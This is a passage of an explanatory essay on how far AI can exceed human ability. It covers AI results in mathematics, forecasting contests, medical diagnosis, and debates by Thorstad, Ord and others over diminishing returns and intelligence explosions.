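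Other fields need other kinds of test. Developers can test AI systems against each other, so the standard rises as the systems improve. They could also judge systems by whether they make scientific discoveries, but Genewein and colleagues note that such feedback would be slow and infrequent. People can often recognize work that is better than anything they could produce, as readers do with novels, so human grading should allow progress somewhat beyond the graders' own level, but it's hard to say how far.

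### What happened in 2025 and 2026

If human text, data or concepts imposed a general limit at the human level, AI progress should have slowed as models reached it. One way to check is to put people and AI systems on the same scale, as General-Purpose AI Policy Lab does in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. The lab uses the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A test counts as harder if fewer systems do well on it, and a system scores higher for doing well on harder tests. The lab entered groups of people as if they were AI models.

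| Group | Score | When the best AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The dates come from a straight line that the lab fitted to the best models' scores, so their even spacing isn't separate evidence of steady progress. The human scores are also uncertain, since most groups had results from only two to four tests. The score for top performers is based on two results, one from a leading player of a geography game and one from a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

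The lab also left out eight of the 38 tests because they were easy for people but had been hard for AI. When it included them, average people appeared more capable than experts, mainly because researchers had rarely given both groups the same tests. The table therefore covers only technical and scientific questions with definite answers. One reader objected that employers still hire people at all of these levels. The lab agreed that an AI that matches experts on its tests can't necessarily do their jobs.

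Epoch AI's figures show no slowdown after models passed the expert level in the table. The best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, above that trend.

Progress in mathematics was even faster. FrontierMath is a set of hard problems that Epoch AI uses to test models, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best AI score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch said the test could no longer tell the best models apart.

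AI has succeeded in mathematical research as well as on test problems, though success on tests does not guarantee success in research. In June 2026, the best AI system scored six out of ten on First Proof, a set of previously unseen mathematical problems. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that AI still fell short of top mathematicians. Less than four months later, OpenAI released an AI system's results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given the system.

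*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the system fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The results included 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false, so the system was doing more than searching through cases.

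djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems mathematicians and AI had resolved. They resolved 32 in the six months before December 2026, mostly through AI, and fewer than that from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. Since the ranking counts how often papers mention a problem, these were mostly problems that many people had thought about.

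The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on November 20, 2026, after working on it with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, which independent mathematicians checked with several programs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement.

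These results show that training on human text doesn't limit AI to what people have already done. Within a few months, AI went from being worse at mathematics than the best people to solving problems those people had failed to solve. Alpöge guided some of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could do alone. But OpenAI's system mostly worked from a single prompt for each problem.

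### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

A system could solve open problems by combining known methods better than people do, in which case the abstraction barrier might still exist. Mathematicians say the proofs contain both familiar and new ideas.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says that two of OpenAI's solutions use a trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a few unexpected places, but OpenAI's system applied it to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative". He also says that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

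Others credit the systems with more than that. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers and expects that people who understood the ideas could use them for many other things. Jared Lichtman, who spent four years proving a related result, said GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems belonged in "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs.

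Alpöge's account of the Riemann hypothesis includes both kinds of contribution. The proof builds on an argument Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem. That argument relies on a kind of repetition that is hard to find among whole numbers. Alpöge thought of combining two methods, one of them new, that already worked together in a simple setting. Claude then proposed replacing the missing repetition with a chain of mathematical transformations. The chain's length grows with the square root of the range of numbers, so a range of a million would need about a thousand transformations. Alpöge says this proposal should astonish other mathematicians and was one of dozens of such moments.

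It will take time to judge how new the ideas are, because some of the proofs are very hard for people to read. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version of that proof would run to about 60,000 pages, though Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify it greatly. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but not how much people will learn from it. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Litt tells a story, which he says is not a prediction, in which mathematical progress stalls although AI is superhuman at mathematics.

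The search for unusual elliptic curves is a clearer example of AI relying on a human idea. An elliptic curve is a type of equation in two unknowns. Its rank is roughly the number of separate solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports that mathematicians took 18 years to make their last improvement to the record, which raised it to at least 29. In August 2026 Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31, which took it only days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*.

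In October, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, announced that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a rank of at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32*, a page kept by the mathematician Andrej Dujella, lists 32 separate solutions, so anyone with a computer can check them.

*Quanta* covered the contest in November in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. AI made the search much faster and helped raise the record rank from 29 to 32, but the searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. So far, AI has not supplied a new method or settled the open question of whether ranks can grow forever.

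The strong claim that AI can only repeat or slightly rearrange what people wrote no longer looks plausible. Lerchner's claim is harder to test with mathematics, because every problem is already written in symbols that people defined. A better test would be whether an AI can find a concept in raw measurements that is as useful as force was to Newton.

### Fields without a reliable check

The evaluation problem matters least in mathematics, so superhuman results there are weak evidence that developers can solve it elsewhere. If grading is the main obstacle, AI should go far beyond people where computers can check the answers and stay closer to the human level where only people can judge them. The results so far largely fit this prediction, since models that can solve famous open problems are still unreliable at Epoch's open-ended research tasks.

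The difference could also be temporary. Developers have put a lot of effort into mathematics and programming partly because work in those fields is easy to check, so other abilities may be taking longer. Practice in one field can also help in another, since planning a long proof and planning a long research project both require noticing when an approach is failing. The best models of 2026 are better at open-ended work than earlier ones, though their training for it never used a standard as exact as a proof checker's.

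The boundary between the two kinds of field also moves. With better simulations, computers can check the answers to more engineering questions. Forecasts and medical diagnoses eventually prove right or wrong, and AI already does well at both. But some judgments take decades to test, and people may never agree on others, such as whether a research question is worth asking.

Parts of AI research can be checked too. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's warning that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. A developer can train two small models in different ways and see which scores higher, so AI systems could find better training methods without any person understanding why they work. Those methods might then improve abilities that are hard to test directly, but the developer would still need some way to find out whether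 they had.

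## How much better than humans it is possible to do

However intelligent an AI system becomes, it will never beat a careful person at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Two players who make no mistakes always draw, and most adults can learn to play without mistakes. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance, and in this game it is zero.

In chess, it is possible to play far better than the best humans. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2,882, the highest any person has reached, and the best programs are rated around 3,600 on separate lists for computers. If the two scales matched, a lead of 700 points would give a program about 98 points from 100 games. Nobody could measure this gap before programs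 surpassed people, because the best players had only one another to compare themselves with.

How far AI can surpass people overall depends on how many domains are like chess. The main dispute is about predicting single events in noisy systems, such as elections and wars.

### Error that nobody can remove

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real-world tasks are like chess. They think that in many other tasks, much of the error can't be eliminated because it comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that trained people are already near the limit. For example, they predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests, especially when the trained people work in teams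 and use simple software.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, makes this argument precise. It is the square of the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, then

expected score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

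No forecaster can reduce the first part, and the second is the forecaster's error. If the true chance is 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and can expect a score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.6 can expect 0.22. Although 0.22 is well above zero, even a perfect forecaster could improve on it by only 0.01.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "true chance". A tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads for anyone who just watches it. The mathematician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues used a machine that tossed a coin so consistently that it always landed the same way up. For someone who knew how the machine worked, the result was practically certain.

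A better mind may also find information that changes the chance. Suppose an event has a 70% chance given what most forecasters know, but clever research would reveal which of two equally likely situations applies. The chance is 95% in one and 45% in the other. A forecaster who did the research could expect a score of 0.0475 in the first situation and 0.2475 in the second, or about 0.15 on average. This is well below the 0.21 that looked like a limit.

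Sometimes nobody can get the information needed for a prediction. Sotala quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. No forecaster in 1870 could have known whether those three eggs would be male or female.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) develops Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems, such as proving theorems. But most decisions concern complex systems such as people, markets and ecosystems, where he thinks extra reasoning soon runs out of reliable information. For example, crime statistics can show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system could predict who will commit which crime at which moment,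 because nobody has records of everyone's feelings and circumstances from one moment to the next.

The example is convincing about individual crimes, but it doesn't show how close people are to the limit. An AI that couldn't name next month's burglars might still predict far better than the police which streets they will choose. Heylighen also accepts that, given good data, neural networks can find patterns people have missed, such as the molecular causes of cancer.

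Like Kevin Kelly, he stresses the need for experiments, and he adds that no AI system can get new data on its own. The second claim is harder to accept, because an AI system can choose the experiments even if people or robots carry them out.

A small advantage can add up over many decisions, even when each outcome stays uncertain. Kahneman and Klein cite poker and warfare as fields where luck matters but the best decisions still reliably improve the chances of success. Someone who wins 52% of even bets will be ahead after 1,000 bets about 90% of the time, and almost always after 10,000. So an AI that could predict single events only slightly better than humans could still do much better over a long series of decisions.

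### What human experts do

Sotala looks for room to improve on human experts by dividing expertise into recognizing patterns and running mental simulations. An experienced firefighter who sees a typical garage fire recognizes it and knows at once what to do. In an unfamiliar situation, such as when a person is trapped in an awkward place, the firefighter imagines attaching a rescue harness in different ways and works out which would injure the person.

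People can run only small mental simulations, which according to Klein usually involve about three causes and six steps. One professor used three quantities (inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate) to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would develop after communism. But he expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he had not accounted for the government's reluctance to close unproductive factories.

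Sotala suggests that an AI with a larger working memory could include many more causes in its model. It could also write out the model in full, so that after a mistake like the professor's it could add the missing cause and try again. Several parts of the system could also research different questions at once, without each having to read the same background material, as people on a team must.

When Sotala wrote in 2016, machines had already shown that it is possible to do somewhat better than humans at pattern recognition. A program that looked at what people "liked" on Facebook could judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could. Weather forecasting was once mostly guesswork, and became a field with real experts after meteorologists developed better theories. So how predictable a field is depends partly on who is predicting.

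The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest that began in 2011, provides the best evidence that professionals can perform far below what is possible. Its best participants, called superforecasters, were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts who could read classified information. At the end of the first year, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.125, compared with 0.185 for the other participants, where lower is better. (Sotala reports these scores as 0.25 and 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 2.) Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

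Trained analysts in 2010 were not close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that superforecasters have since reached it. But superforecasters have ordinary working memories, and many spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so it would be surprising if they had used all the available information.

Sotala also cites a long-running study of exceptionally talented young people, which suggests that extra ability remains useful at the top of the human range. Among people in the top 1%, 32% of the highest quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the lowest quarter. The highest quarter was also more likely to have patents (7.5% compared with 3.8%), and the share was 19% in a group selected as the top one in 10,000. These figures can't show whether extra ability remains useful above the human range.

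### Medical diagnosis

Medicine now provides a direct test. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system uses several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a study, published in *Science* in October, in which generalist physicians worked through the same kind of simulation.

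| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Microsoft had reported a similar result a year earlier. King and Nori wrote in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy objected in *AI vs doctors* (2025) that the 21 physicians were not allowed to use textbooks or consult colleagues, which they would do in practice.

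The newer study partly answers this objection. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the physicians' accuracy on the hard cases as 22% without textbooks and internet searches and 36% with them. Reference materials therefore closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. But the physicians still worked without colleagues, and hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams, whom the study did not test.

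The results show a lot of room above a generalist working alone, but they don't measure headroom, which is the room above the best human performance. Doctors had eventually worked out the diagnoses in the journal's cases, sometimes with more time and more tests, so a good enough team might score much higher than 36%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation also didn't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans to study this with real patients at a Boston hospital.

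MAI-DxO scored about the same on typical cases as on very hard ones, and no better on the journal's cases in 2026 than in 2025. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because the case records lack the information needed to make the diagnosis. These results are only weak evidence of that, since the test conditions may also have changed between the two versions.

A doctor making a diagnosis has an advantage over a political forecaster, because the patient already has the disease and the right test can often reveal it, while the result of next year's election doesn't exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that forecasting leaves little room to do better than humans, but wrong about how many other tasks are like that.

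### Forecasting contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares professional forecasters with bots, programs that use language models to research a question and estimate probabilities. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of these, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one, mostly by taking the median, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

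The head-to-head score depends on how much probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means a team gave that outcome about 22% more probability than the other team did, for instance 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores for every season with a professional team.

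| Season | Professionals' average lead per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Chance could easily have produced a lead as small as the last one. The professionals still did better as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

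The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring. In September, AI systems took the top two places, which *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported as the first win for an AI. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people, but has since changed his mind. The winner of a large contest usually needs some luck as well as skill, so the Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison between teams.

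A different test gave a similar result. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done since. It planned to collect new ones in fall 2026.

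### Whether a tie is a ceiling or a crossing

If trained people are already at the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stay level. Two seasons of near-ties fit this prediction. So far, at least on Metaculus, AI has not meaningfully outperformed teams of trained people, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that it won't.

AI would also tie with people for a while if it were on its way to surpassing them. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by only 3½ points to 2½ in 1997, but the narrow margin did not mean that chess programs had reached a ceiling. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, draws a parallel with the history of chess and argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are failing.

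A third possibility is that bots do about as well as people because they rely on people's opinions. They read human analysis in the news, and on some questions they can see a market price. A system that copied a good human forecast would only match it, even if much better forecasts were possible.

Market prices provide a second standard, since they combine the judgments of many people with money at stake. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, compares 527 forecasters with a baseline that just repeats the market price the forecasters were shown. It finds that 442 did worse than this baseline and none demonstrably beat it. Superforecasters and Cassi's system both scored a little better, but chance could explain the difference.

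Against this, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the founder of an AI company told Alexander the company's system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Steady profits on that scale would mean prices contain errors an AI can find. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, and a program can profit without being better at forecasting if it reacts to news a few seconds before anyone else.

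The Metaculus results suggest that at least one of the teams was not at the limit. If both had known the true chances, they would have given the same probabilities and tied on every question. In the spring, however, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The published margin of error implies that scores on individual questions typically differed by about 18 points, so at least one team must often have been wrong about the chances. But these errors could have had little effect on accuracy. If the true chance is 0.7 and the teams say 0.65 and 0.75, each team's expected Brier score is only 0.0025 worse than the best possible. With errors that small, large gains would have to come from new information.

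More questions would help show whether AI and the professionals are both near the limit of what is possible, or whether AI is just passing the professionals' level. With 99 questions, the margin of error was about 3.6 points, so either team could have had a real lead of a point or two. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,300 questions answered by both teams. If AI still had no lead over several contests of that size, even with better models and more research time, it would be much more plausible that both were near the limit. A growing lead for AI would show that the professionals had not been at the limit.

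Researchers could also check whether AI finds information that people miss. Suppose professionals give each of a hundred events a 70% chance, while an AI gives half of them a 95% chance and the rest a 45% chance. If about 95% of the first group and 45% of the second happen, the AI has distinguished cases that looked the same to the professionals, and some of the error that seemed irreducible could have been avoided.

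Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will surpass people because they consider the use of tools part of human intelligence, so they think the fair comparison is with people who have AI to help them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view, which it summarizes as superintelligence being "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". In chess, people working with programs lost their advantage over programs alone once the programs were good enough. Two amateurs with ordinary computers won a 2005 tournament that allowed any mixture of people and programs, but a player who overruled one of today's best programs would usually make its moves worse. Forecasters could test whether the same is true in their field by letting professionals revise an AI's probabilities and checking whether the revisions improve accuracy.

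## Whether diminishing returns would stop progress or only slow it

Even in fields where AI could do far better than people, each improvement may be harder to make than the one before. Thorstad makes the fullest case for expecting this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI systems will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

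Most people who make this claim have hyperbolic growth in mind, which speeds up so much that the quantity would become infinite on a definite date. In a model of Bostrom's, AI becomes twice as intelligent in 7.5 months, a thousand times as intelligent in 17.9 months, and would become infinitely intelligent at 18 months. Such growth rarely lasts. Thorstad recounts that a famous 1960 paper fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth is slowing.

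Exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same percentage each year, is less extreme. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. He thinks exponential growth is often too slow to count as an intelligence explosion. But either rate would take AI far beyond the human level if it continued for long enough.

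Thorstad made this distinction himself in an October 2025 interview with Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He said that some people now defend the weaker claim that AI will keep improving but not at an accelerating rate, and that this claim needs "an entirely different discussion". He was also wary of forecasts from either side. He said skeptics had repeatedly announced that AI would never do something, only for AI to do it six months later.

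### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad first argues that sustained accelerating growth would be extraordinary, so anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence. This argument applies only to claims about speed. Someone who expects AI to go far beyond the human level at an ordinary pace still needs evidence, but isn't predicting an unusual kind of growth.

He then argues that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one, although stricter testing rules explain part of the fall. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas would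 be just as well hidden from them.

In both examples, progress continued but took more effort. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Diminishing returns mainly slow progress, unless the effort required eventually exceeds what anyone can fund.

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. Better chips, for example, require mines, factories and power plants, which take time to build. This too would mostly slow progress rather than stop it. But Thorstad adds that people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for so long that the best ones may already be close to the best possible. That would limit how much further software could improve and make superintelligence harder to achieve.

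His fourth reason is that growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes chips overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Physical limits could prevent superintelligence only if they stopped progress before AI got far beyond the human level. The limits on today's chips apply to one technology, and the brain shows that much more energy-efficient hardware can exist.

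Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear growth in performance, or the same gain each year. If so, each gain could cost many times as much as the last, and people might be unable to afford the gains that lead to superintelligence. This argument depends on how one measures performance.

None of the five reasons implies that superintelligence is impossible in principle, and Thorstad says they don't make even an intelligence explosion physically impossible.

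### Eighteen times as many researchers

Thorstad's best evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to achieve the same percentage growth.

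The same period shows how much progress is possible despite diminishing returns. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, which multiplied it by about three million. Companies achieved this while increasing the number of researchers 18-fold.

Thorstad calls this pattern unsustainable because companies can't keep multiplying the number of human researchers. But if AI systems did the research, the better chips and algorithms they produced would let developers run more of them. Whether this would add enough researchers to sustain progress depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

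### A slowdown and a ceiling

A simple equation shows the difference between slower progress and progress that stops. Let *A* be the ability of the best AI system, and suppose that

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*r*,

where d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* increases. The exponent *r* represents how much a better system speeds up further improvement. If *r* is 1, a system with a hundred times the ability improves a hundred times as fast, which gives exponential growth. If *r* is ½, it improves only ten times as fast, and if *r* is 2, it improves ten thousand times as fast.

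The table shows how long *A* takes to grow from 1 to 100 and to 10,000. The units of time are arbitrary. The last row uses logistic growth, d*A*/d*t* = *A* − *A*²/1,000, which is almost exponential at first but has a ceiling at 1,000.

| Type of growth | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = −1 | 5,000 | 50 million |
| *r* = 0 (linear) | 99 | 9,999 |
| *r* = ½ | 18 | 198 |
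| *r* = 1 (exponential) | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| *r* = 2 (hyperbolic) | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Logistic, with a ceiling at 1,000 | 4.7 | Never |

When *r* is ½, the second hundredfold increase takes ten times as long as the first. Percentage growth slows greatly, but *A* still passes 10,000 and every higher level, because only logistic growth has a ceiling.

A slowdown can still make a level impossible to reach in practice. If the unit of time were a year and *r* were −1, developers would need 50 million years to reach 10,000, and nobody would pay for research for that long. The skeptic therefore doesn't have to prove that there is a ceiling, but does have to show that the slowdown is extreme, much worse than in the row for *r* = ½.

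The equation also doesn't rule out a ceiling. Diminishing returns never stop growth in models of this type, but Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is only because the models use simple powers of *A*. With more flexible equations, growth can easily level off. In Chalmers's example, where gains halve with each generation of AI, growth levels off at a total improvement of about 21%.

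### Where the exponent comes from

Economists estimate *r* from the returns to research, meaning how much extra progress comes from extra research. Many models of AI progress start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *L*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*).

In Jones's work, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent *λ* reflects the penalty for working in parallel, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, *r* is 1 − *β*, which is less than 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

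Ord explains how Tom Davidson and colleagues adapted the equation in 2026 for AI systems that do research as well as people. They let *A* stand for the efficiency of these systems. With an amount of computing power *C*, the number of AI researchers is then *C* × *A*, because a system that needs half as much computing power can run in twice as many copies. Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *C*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*),

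so *r* is now 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. Suppose that *λ* is 0.4. If *β* is 0.3, *r* is 1.1 and growth is hyperbolic. If *β* is 0.6, *r* is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential, but *A* still increases without limit.

The figures for Moore's law give a rough idea of how the two exponents compare. The growth rate stayed the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold and transistors three-million-fold, so 18^*λ* must equal 3,000,000^*β*, which makes *β* about a fifth of *λ*. By this estimate, Moore's law would have accelerated if AI systems running on the new chips had done all the research. Bloom's figure is evidence that research gets harder, but not that it gets harder too quickly for AI researchers to keep up.

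This estimate leaves out the factories and equipment that chip research needs, and AI algorithms may follow a different pattern from chips. Ord also points out that greater efficiency produces more AI labor rather than smarter AI. He calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. A labour explosion, like running more copies of a human-level system, is more a route to collective superintelligence than to quality superintelligence.

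### How long each round takes

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described what might happen if AI did the research behind Moore's law. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which computing speed would be infinite.

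Ord's main result explains why growth wouldn't become infinite in a limited time. AI improves in rounds, because researchers have to design, build and test one system before it can help with the next. Infinite growth would require fitting infinitely many rounds into that time, each shorter than the last. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number can fit, and growth can't become infinite however much each round achieves.

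Progress can still be very fast even if there is a minimum time per doubling. Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or just under four years. After that, speed doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold each year.

Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that each round of improvement takes. A round can take decades if it means inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, or months if it means designing a better way to pretrain models. Rewriting the software that lets a model use tools and plan its work can take seconds. But this changes only a small part of the system, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves.

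He therefore considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over the research, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. This counts against the most explosive forecasts but gives little reason to doubt that superintelligence is achievable. Ord notes that even if AI made research only ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

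### Where progress could level off

Ord lists several ceilings that could end the growth:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner could lose a game that was unfairly set up.
- Resources are limited. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and spreading to others would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer that physics allows.
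- The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best system that could run on the same hardware.
- Training data may lack information that some skills depend on, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have weaknesses that stop it earlier.

The limits on intelligence and resources seem to be far above the human level, at least in most fields. Silicon chips and neural networks have their own limits, but developers could get past these by switching to better technologies. They would have to find those technologies first, and more capable AI should help with that.

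Missing data or weaknesses in the first systems would be more serious, because they could stop progress close to the human level. Ord notes that in fields where no algorithm can score an answer, AI could become far more efficient and still be no better than people.

A ceiling would be hard to detect in advance. In the logistic example, the ceiling at 1,000 lowers the growth rate by 1% when *A* is 10, by 10% when *A* is 100, and by half only when *A* reaches 500. Someone who measured *A* only up to 100 would see almost perfect exponential growth.

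Ord shows that more careful measurement alone can't solve this problem. Whether growth would become infinite depends on the returns to research at every future level of ability, so measurements over a limited period can neither prove nor rule it out. Returns that are high today could later fall, or low ones recover after a breakthrough. The same reasoning applies to ceilings. Ord still counts today's returns as some evidence, and also suggests looking at whether returns are rising or falling and how short each round can become.

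### Whether exponential effort buys only linear gains

Thorstad bases his claim about linear gains on a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues. They looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and modeling underground oil. In all five, computing power had grown exponentially while performance rose in roughly a straight line. Thorstad also notes that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

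In chess and Go, the straight line comes partly from the way people measure skill. Ord explains that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. Adding 400 points to a player's rating multiplies those odds by ten, and adding 120 points roughly doubles them. If a program gained 120 points every year, its rating would rise linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent rose exponentially. Ord sees no clear reason to prefer either description.

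Returns to computing power still diminish. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 points, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.2 each time, so a hundred times the computing power gives only ten times the odds. But exponential growth in computing power still brings exponential growth in strength, at half the rate. The argument from diminishing returns is stronger in some other fields. Weather forecasters measure performance in days, and each extra day of accurate forecasting is much harder to achieve than the last, because small errors keep multiplying.

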